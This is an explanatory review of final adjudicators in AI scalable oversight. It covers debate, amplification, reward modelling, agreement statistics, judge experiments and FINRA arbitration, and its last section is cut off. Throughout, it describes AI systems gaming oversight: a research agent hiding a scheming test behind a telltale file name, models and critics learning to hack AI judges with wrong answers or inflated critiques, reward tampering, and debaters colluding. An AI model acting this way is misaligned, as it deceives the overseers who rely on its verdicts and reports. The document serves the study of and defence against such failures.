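# Single trusted adjudicators for unverifiable claims in AI oversight

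## Why AI oversight schemes end with a judge

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system's answers and actions are correct and safe, both during training and after deployment. For easy tasks, a person can check the work directly. This stops being enough as AI systems outperform people at more kinds of work, so for about a decade researchers have worked on methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, a problem they call scalable oversight. Most of these methods hand the bulk of the checking to other AI systems but still end with a final adjudicator: a person, a trusted model or a small panel whose decision on a contested question gets no further review within the scheme.

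*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI company that keeps a research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question about AI research. It works for perhaps twelve hours on something that would take people one to two weeks, then returns a document much like a research paper. Suppose the paper concludes that the company's next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flaw it could contain. The agent might have tipped off the model under test by saving the evaluation as "scheming_test.py", in which case the conclusion could be wrong even though every number in the paper was accurate.

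The employee who receives the paper can rerun some of the code, read a sample of the logs and ask a second AI system for criticism. The second system may object that the file name revealed the test to the model. The first may answer that the model ignored file names. The employee now has two claims to assess instead of one, and the company still needs someone to sign off on releasing the model or holding it back.

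### Three kinds of unverifiable claim

An unverifiable claim is one that the adjudicator has no way to settle by the time the decision is due. Claims are unverifiable for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help.

Some claims take too much work or time to check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of designing the best transit system, a question too large for a person to evaluate, and notes that a question may require more kinds of expertise than any one person has. The employee with the research paper has a milder version of this problem, since redoing one to two weeks of work for every paper would cancel the benefit of having the agent. A claim about how a model will behave over the next year can be checked, but only once the year has passed.

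Other claims rest on evidence that the adjudicator may not see. Irving and Askell point out that two debaters who have watched a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who has not. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the point general. Two runs of an AI system can leave identical records even if the system kept to its goal in one and strayed from it in the other. Anyone who reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, and adding more readers does not help. The paper's everyday example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so only a search of the literature can settle the question. The overseer needs access to the missing evidence but cannot always have it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions suspicious actions that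 involve privileged or highly sensitive information, which human auditors may have no right to read.

Other claims depend on judgment or values. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" when it lacks clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. One of their examples is judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next model will scheme. Such a question may still have a right answer, whereas a question of values may have none, or one that holds only locally. Irving and Askell cite a game in which the right share of money to return to an investor differs between communities. Buhl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by excluding value judgments from their agent's scope.

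The paper on the next model could have all of these problems at once. The work is expensive to repeat, the telltale file name may appear only in logs that the employee never receives, and even a clean experiment doesn't show how far its result applies to real use.

### Where debate, amplification and reward modelling stop

Three proposals from 2018 set the pattern for later schemes. Each is meant to turn a judgment too hard for a person into one that a person can make.

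In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, and each system is trained to win as often as it can. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to see every point about both places, because each side has reason to pick the strongest objection available, and one line of argument between two strong players is evidence about all the lines they left out. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

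A mathematical example shows how little the judge might have to do. One system states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. The first system must then split that half in the same way, and the process repeats until the dispute is about a single number, which the judge checks for primality. Irving and colleagues use such examples to argue that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks could settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. Without the players' help, the same judge could settle only questions in P, a much smaller class.

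They call this an analogy. A debate over the research paper would end on something like "the model would have noticed the file name" rather than "this number is prime", and the judge would have to decide whether to believe it. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a learned predictor of human verdicts to decide most debates, but the predictor imitates people, so their judgment still sets the standard.

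*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different approach, called iterated amplification. A person facing a hard question poses an easier subquestion, and a copy of the AI system answers it. After a fixed number of rounds, the person decides the answer to the original question. The system is then trained to predict, on its own, what the person and the copies would answer together, and the improved system helps the person with harder questions. At the start, the system's answers are random and the person does all the useful work. If everything goes well, the final system approximates an exponentially large team of copies of that person.

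This process has no outside score for whether an answer is good. Christiano and colleagues say the standard is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, a step that usually involves both facts and value judgments. A second model can learn to imitate the person's steps, which saves labour, but it also learns the person's standard. Their experiments used five toy computational tasks with a hand-written program in the person's place, and they acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can break up real questions in this way.

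In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with a reward model, which learns from a user's feedback to score behaviour as the user would. An AI agent then trains to earn high scores. In the recursive version, an agent that has learned a narrow task this way helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, which later helps with the next. In their example, an agent writes research papers, and a helper agent reviews whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the paper reports them accurately and whether the result is new. The user then uses that review to give feedback. At each level, the user does a smaller share of the work and each of their judgments counts for more. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors at one level become larger ones at the next. They also warn that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the work,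 the new agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

Methods like these last two can be called recursive oversight. They split a hard judgment into easier ones or use overseen AI to help oversee stronger AI, and they ultimately depend on a human judgment. Debate can also be recursive. In the version Buhl and colleagues describe, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute, and human judges decide only the final sub-problem.

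The difficulty is concentrated in that final sub-problem. Bowkis and colleagues observe that current protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but that some subtasks will remain hard enough that experts disagree. Splitting the question still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider it an open question how often that holds for safety research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

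### Reliability, accuracy and kappa

Reliability is how much adjudicators agree with each other, or with themselves, on the same case. Accuracy is how often their decisions match the truth, when the truth can be known. Reliability is far easier to measure because it only requires judging the same case twice.

Even so, a raw rate of agreement flatters the judges. Two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as comparing the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

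kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 research plans, and each passes 90 and rejects 10. They both pass 84 and both reject 4, so they agree on 88. If each passed plans at random 90 percent of the time, they would agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By this measure, 88 percent agreement is fairly weak. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives several definitions. Under the simplest, each reviewer tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa for the same reviews is 0.76.

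Now suppose both reviewers reject the same 10 plans for statistical mistakes and pass the other 90, so kappa is 1. But 20 of the plans they pass contain a file name that gives the test away, and neither reviewer thinks to look at file names. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) similarly warns that people who label data for educational AI can be perfectly reliable while sharing one bias or misconception.

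The reviewers have made a systematic error, meaning one that a judge repeats on questions of a certain kind, so asking again does not remove it. Adding judges can reduce random error. If three judges each err at random on one case in five, the majority of their separate verdicts is wrong in only about one case in ten, provided that their mistakes are independent. But if all three share a systematic error, the majority verdict repeats it. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out over training and worry about the systematic ones. They rank good human input among the most challenging parts of their safety argument.

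Training makes the problem worse. Rewarding a system for human approval removes the mistakes that judges catch and leaves the ones they miss, so Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to find them. Judge hacking occurs when a system learns in this way to win a judge's approval without deserving it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes strong judges better and weak judges worse, with some threshold of ability in between. This is only an intuition, and they could not say which side of the threshold people fall on.

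Developers want to use debate for questions whose answers they cannot check any other way, because if they could, they would train on those answers directly. This also means that nobody can measure whether the judge was right. Irving and Askell propose testing judges on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and later experiments with debate judges have followed this approach. Buhl and colleagues would rely on similar trials, but they concede that good judgment in a field like mathematics may not generalise to questions that nobody can verify.

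### Capture and manipulation

So far the adjudicator has been honest and the errors accidental, but a party with an interest in the outcome can also cause errors. Capture occurs when selection, pay, loyalty, access or bribery makes an adjudicator's decisions favour a party. Manipulation occurs when a party changes an honest adjudicator's decision by means other than better evidence. The employee is at risk of capture if their bonus depends on releasing the model on time, and of manipulation if they have no stake but find the agent's confident prose persuasive.

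Independent pay and careful selection guard against capture, but they don't help an honest judge who is easy to fool. Irving and colleagues give the example of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. A debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes may be very hard to beat. Leike and colleagues make a related distinction in AI training between reward gaming, in which an agent exploits flaws in how the reward model scores behaviour, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that produces the score, which can include human feedback. They suggest making the reward model more accurate to address gaming and protecting it better to address tampering. Human adjudicators likewise need to be both hard to fool and protected from capture.

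### The case for a final decision

These objections don't rule out relying on one adjudicator, because any chain of review has to end and adding an appeal only moves the last decision to someone else. If the appeal judge reads the same record and has the same blind spots, the appeal adds delay without improving the decision. Training in particular needs many verdicts quickly, and it benefits from consistency. A single adjudicator could at least apply one standard throughout, whereas a system that learns from several judges with different standards may learn to tell which judge is evaluating it.

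Oversight schemes also end with a judge so that someone is responsible for the verdict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated monitoring to direct scarce human attention while leaving the verdict with a named person. Without such a person, people tend to blame the machine. Li and colleagues recall that after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare, the airline tried to hold the chatbot itself responsible, which a tribunal did not accept.

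However, the scheme cannot correct a final adjudicator's mistake, and anyone who wants to corrupt or fool the scheme has a single target. The adjudicator may also be final in name only. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, this happens when the reviewer sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it. Outsiders may not notice, because a record that holds only "accept" or "reject" is no evidence that anyone examined the work, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes. Some newer protocols assume from the start that the adjudicator is fallible. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, allows for a human who carries out a check incorrectly.

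Whether a judge's verdict should be final depends largely on whether a wrong decision can do lasting damage before anyone notices. Buhl and colleagues confine their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad outputs cause little harm and regular retraining limits the rest. Bowkis and colleagues consider a high-stakes case, in which an overoptimistic safety assessment puts a misaligned system into use before anyone finds the error. Finality is therefore easiest to defend for the thousands of small verdicts used to train a system, especially if somebody later audits a sample of them, and hardest to defend for the single verdict that approves its release.

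### What older institutions can and cannot show

People relied on final adjudicators long before AI. Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy for debate, because experts in legal cases explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They thought that a better understanding of when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing debates. Arbitration, sport and scientific publishing offer similar analogies.

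These institutions have practised opponents, who are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Irving and Askell warn that researchers who test debaters picked at random might conclude that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Parties to real disputes have money or careers at stake and years to learn what sways a particular adjudicator. Institutions also change their rules on known dates, so researchers can compare decisions before and after. In a few cases, such as baseball, an instrument now provides correct answers that the original adjudicators never had.

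The comparison has limits. A lawyer argues the client's side, while the systems in an AI debate choose their answers and may choose the same one. An AI system can rehearse against a model of its judge far more often than a lawyer could. Its mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, and a second system with the same weights and training data gives a less independent opinion than another person would. Most institutions settle disputes between parties whose abilities are close to the adjudicator's.

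An institution's failures are probably more informative than its successes. If people with ordinary means can fool an experienced adjudicator, there is little reason to expect a more capable AI system to find it harder. An institution may have worked well for decades because nobody who appeared before it was much cleverer than the adjudicator.

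## Human and AI judges in debate experiments

Researchers test debate judges on questions whose answers only the researchers know, and count how often the judge picks the right one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer to the judge. They generally assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50 percent.

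Early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) staged debates over reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and neither one nor two rounds of argument made judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a passage that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges in this set-up, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. The advantage shrank once the judge could read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the relevant evidence. On tasks with no hidden text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues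 (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### People judging unfamiliar claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used no hidden text, relying instead on topics that most people know little about. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. After excluding people who rushed or failed an attention check, they had 507 participants, who each judged one session.

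Participants stated their beliefs before seeing any argument. Those assigned the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, first said whether humans had managed to build aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the true account, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. In the debate condition, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one account in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants instead questioned a single copy that defended one account. About half the people in each condition started with the wrong general belief,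 so the researchers could count changes of mind in both directions.

The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right statement at each stage. The last two rows give the percentage of three-person groups that did so.

| Condition | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6 | 58.4 | |
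| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Vote of three people, weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |

Of the 92 people in the plain debate condition, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Of the 80 people in the consultancy condition, who heard from a single persuasive adviser, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy did not improve. Yet average confidence rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

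This is good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, but much weaker evidence that it produced a reliable judge. The debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. With only 92 people, the final score of 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the group may have done no better than chance. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20 to 44 percent but still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

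Some participants answered a final question about a different claim on the same topic, which tested whether the debate had changed their wider belief. Their accuracy was about the same as in the plain debate condition, but not significantly better than chance.

Judges' confidence helped somewhat to identify correct verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 after the debate, 75 percent were right. But only 28 percent of judgments met that threshold, so an oversight scheme that relied on confident verdicts would need another way to decide the rest.

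### AI models in the judge's seat

Carro and colleagues had eight AI models judge the same debates, all of them weaker than the debaters by standard benchmarks. The five commercial models already chose the right statement about 85 to 93 percent of the time before reading the debates. Debate significantly improved only one of them, GPT-5.2, from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

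To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent with the false belief and rose from 91 to 93 percent with the true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, improving from 50 to 60 percent overall. The instructions may have confused the models, which had to answer from the assigned point of view but also change their minds if the debate gave them good reason.

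One explanation for the mixed results is that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the commercial models already had many of these facts. Another is that debate helps only when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to benefit much from their arguments, and the small open models may be too weak to follow them. Carro and colleagues consider the second explanation tentative, because human judges did benefit from debate and are presumably further from the debaters in ability than any of the model judges.

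Success with human judges does not show that debate works with a cheaper AI judge. In the original debate proposal, a model would decide most debates by predicting a human judge's verdict. An ordinary model asked for its own verdict is a different kind of judge and must be tested separately.

### Votes and discussions

A natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several. For the voting results in the table, Carro and colleagues sorted individual answers into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The people in each group had read the same debate but never met. Under majority voting, 31 groups were right before the debate and 45 after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, the numbers were 33 and 47. Weighted voting gave the best human result, 65.3 percent, but its lead over a simple majority was two groups, the same as before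 the debate.

Voting was much less useful when the members shared a mistake. In half the groups, most members had started with the wrong general belief. Even with weighted votes, only 44 percent of these groups were right after the debate. Jury theory predicts this when errors are correlated.

Discussion did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four participants talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Other participants joined a chat in which two AI models argued opposite sides. Their accuracy improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

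Discussion could do harm in panels of AI models. The researchers built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave most of the copies one belief and the rest the opposite one, and had them discuss the debate. In panels of three, the lone dissenter gave up a right answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong answer 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for copies in the minority were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. The correct minorities had been more confident than the incorrect ones, so lack of confidence does not explain why they gave way. However, the difference in how often correct and incorrect minorities gave way was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for confidence, and it may only mean that the models held the false beliefs more firmly.

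The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave way 11.1 percent of the time and incorrect ones 27.8 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, but it does give a reason to avoid panels in which several copies of one model talk until they agree. Enlarging a panel from three members to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy.

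### When the judge has seen the AI system's answer

Carro and colleagues told their participants nothing about which statement the AI system would have chosen for itself. An employee who receives a research paper from an AI agent, however, can see the agent's conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges in this position. Their participants knew that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75 percent of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent.

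In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants made a guess, questioned an OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

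The conversation with the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, and the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly. When the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate. This comparison matters most for oversight because a judge adds nothing by agreeing with a correct answer. The researchers had not planned it in advance, though, so it needs to be replicated.

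Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer even though the chatbot's initial answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot simply supported the right answer this time. In 40, the person drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a skilled deceiver or a system whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

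The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, most of whom answered 48 questions in the same fields over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73 percent, and the group without it scored 74 percent. The suggested questions may not have been very good, since experts thought only about 40 percent of them were likely to help a non-expert.

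After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true in a second wave that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims in the answer. Checking an answer's true statements can therefore make it look sound despite one decisive error. The employee from the earlier example would make this mistake by confirming every number in the agent's paper and overlooking the file name that revealed the test.

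Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied far more, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer lowers good researchers' scores, but the result is a reason to test whether judges should form their own view before seeing the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an optimistic result from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people consulting a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. People who answered factual questions correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had exposed the chatbot's errors, people who sent more messages should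 have answered correctly more often. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the chatbot said. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

The reanalysis does not prove this explanation, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and the pattern did not appear on the reading-comprehension questions. But it shows why an oversight method should have to outperform simply accepting the AI system's answer. Recchia and colleagues also want methods compared with open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it chooses and a person judges it without further help. They knew of no public test in which a method had outperformed open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model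 as the consultant. The experiment by Carro and colleagues was not such a test, because its consultants defended assigned statements and were wrong half the time by design.

### Using debate to label answers

Training needs a verdict on each answer a model produces, so Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way of labelling answers right or wrong. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, reviews the solution and either agrees or disagrees. The two then argue their positions before a weaker model, which gives the verdict. Neither debater is assigned a position, and the judge sees the whole problem. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

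The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They compared debate with a version in which the proposer defended its solution and no critic replied. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers stayed roughly the same. Accepting fewer wrong answers is valuable for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

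Debate had no measurable effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of these pairings and found that the judge had verified the solution for itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. The judge was summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a judge, a developer could check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge still verifies solutions for itself when it has a critic.

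In the pairings where debate helped, removing every speech after the opening statements left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. A single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit and required fewer resources than a full debate.

### Letting the debaters settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the debaters' aim from winning to agreeing. Two strong models start with different answers. In each turn, they look for the exact point where they disagree, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

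The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak judges answered 19.6 percent of these correctly on their own. They reached 49.2 percent with debate, 57.0 percent after reading separate arguments from the two models, and 62.1 percent with the collaborative method. Picking between the two models at random would have scored 50 percent, so the debates did not help these judges choose a side. The benefit of collaboration was large for one pair of models, but for the other pair separate arguments did slightly better.

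The strong models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, doing so in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues counted. The judge was nominally the final adjudicator, but the models being overseen had already made the decision. Because agreement was so common, most of the wrong verdicts must have come from cases where both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They assume that the models are reasonably honest and follow instructions. The method may improve the answers of such models, but it offers little protection against models that share an error or a reason to mislead.

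### How training produces judge hacking

In all these experiments, the debaters gained nothing from winning and had no chance to learn from a verdict. A model trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback does learn from verdicts. It writes many answers, an AI judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Every judge accepts some wrong answers, which get the same reward as right ones. If those wrong answers are easier to produce, the model learns to produce more of them.

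In judge hacking, a judge that was accurate at the start of training becomes inaccurate because it sees more of the kind of answer it gets wrong. This requires no intent to deceive and no change in the judge. Accuracy measured correctly before training can therefore be a poor predictor of the judge's accuracy a few hundred steps later.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows the process in very small models doing school mathematics. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. With one judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent during training, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached nearly 100 percent and accuracy fell to 2 percent. The mistakes could look ordinary. In one accepted solution, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn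 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang's main question is what determines how soon and how badly a model fools its judge. It could be the gap in ability between the two, or the quality of the judge, meaning how well it separates right answers from wrong ones at the start. Wang trained two small models against several judges, in 12 combinations, and better judges ended up less badly fooled. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over the model it was scoring was fooled about 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they scored, whereas oversight is mainly concerned with judges smaller than the models they score.

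### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent could keep a judge from being fooled in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed fixed during training. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided.

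The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and each side's reward was the share in its favour. If six favoured the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded correct answers directly and showed what an ideal judge might achieve.

In the ordinary version, the model's accuracy rose to 72.6 percent and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Taking eight verdicts did not prevent this, because the model learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. With a critic, accuracy rose to 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth about as strongly as before. Training on correct answers reached 77.3 percent, 4.7 points above the ordinary version's peak, so debate recovered 2.1 points, or 45 percent, of that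 gap.

The steadiness matters more than the two extra points because, when the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. A method whose accuracy stays steady is therefore much safer to use than one that reaches a similar accuracy and then declines.

An even weaker judge was easier to hack, but an extra round of debate offset this. This suggests that later speeches, which hardly changed verdicts in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, may be more useful during training. The finding does not settle Wang's question, because using a weaker judge both lowers judge quality and widens the gap.

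The critic learned to hack the judge too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe critiques that pointed out real mistakes but used bold type and capital letters and insisted the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, and solution accuracy collapsed. The researchers got their good results only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

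Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may be dishonest, because only the first solution matters after training and the critic's job is to attack it as hard as possible. But they worry that a word limit that restrains the critic may also prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw. The final adjudicator in a debate therefore has to guard against both parties, and a rule that restrains one can make the other's mistakes harder to see. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, so two systems that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

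### Known answers and short sessions

Developers using debate or recursive oversight should keep measuring the judge's accuracy while a system trains against it. They could mix in questions with known answers, leave those answers out of the reward, and check whether the judge's verdicts increasingly diverge from them. Kenton and colleagues could detect the hacking only because they had known answers for every problem.

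This kind of check is weakest for unverifiable claims, since good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to them. For tasks without clear right answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest experiments that treat a more powerful AI judge's answers as correct. These would show where the weaker judge disagrees with the stronger one, but not where both are wrong.

The sessions were also short. Carro's participants read about 600 words of debate, and Recchia's freelancers had about 20 minutes for each question. The research agent described earlier produces work that would take people one to two weeks. A longer debate might give a judge time to find the decisive point or give a skilled debater more room to hide it. These experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

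The human judges also never faced a system trained against people like them, including when they scored 57.6 percent after a debate. In these experiments, systems were trained only against AI judges. Carro and colleagues' debaters followed instructions to defend a fixed statement, so the results describe typical arguments and not the most misleading ones that a system could find.

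## Arbitrators chosen by the parties in securities disputes

The parties to an American securities dispute help choose who decides it, whereas the debaters in the debate experiments had no say in which judges the researchers assigned. A customer who believes a financial adviser cheated them usually cannot sue, because the contract for a brokerage account almost always requires arbitration, a private hearing that ends in a binding decision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's government-supervised self-regulator, runs these hearings and supplies the arbitrators.

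Customers commonly complain that an adviser misrepresented an investment or traded too often to earn commissions. The arbitrator may have to decide what the adviser said in a phone call years ago, whether the customer understood the risk, and how much of the loss the firm should repay. Documents help with some of these questions, but there is no known correct award to check the arbitrator's decision against.

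### Lists, strikes and fees

A claim of up to $100,000 generally goes to one arbitrator and a larger claim to three. FINRA's *How Parties Select Arbitrators* sets out the steps for choosing a single arbitrator. A computer draws ten names at random from the qualified people near the hearing location. Each side may strike up to four names for any reason and then ranks the rest. FINRA combines the rankings and appoints the highest-ranked person who is available.

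In larger cases, the parties choose from three such lists. One has ten people qualified to chair a panel, another has 15 "public" arbitrators, who have no disqualifying ties to the financial industry, and the last has ten people who do have such ties. Either side may strike every name on the last list to keep industry people off the panel. FINRA screens out arbitrators with known conflicts, such as an account at the firm in the dispute. A party can also object to an arbitrator for bias if the bias is "definite and capable of reasonable demonstration".

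Arbitrators earn money only from the cases they get, so an arbitrator whom the parties keep striking earns nothing. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) puts the fee at $300 for a hearing of up to four hours, with a supplement for the chair, so a typical four-day case pays between $1,200 and $2,900.

### Awards that courts rarely overturn

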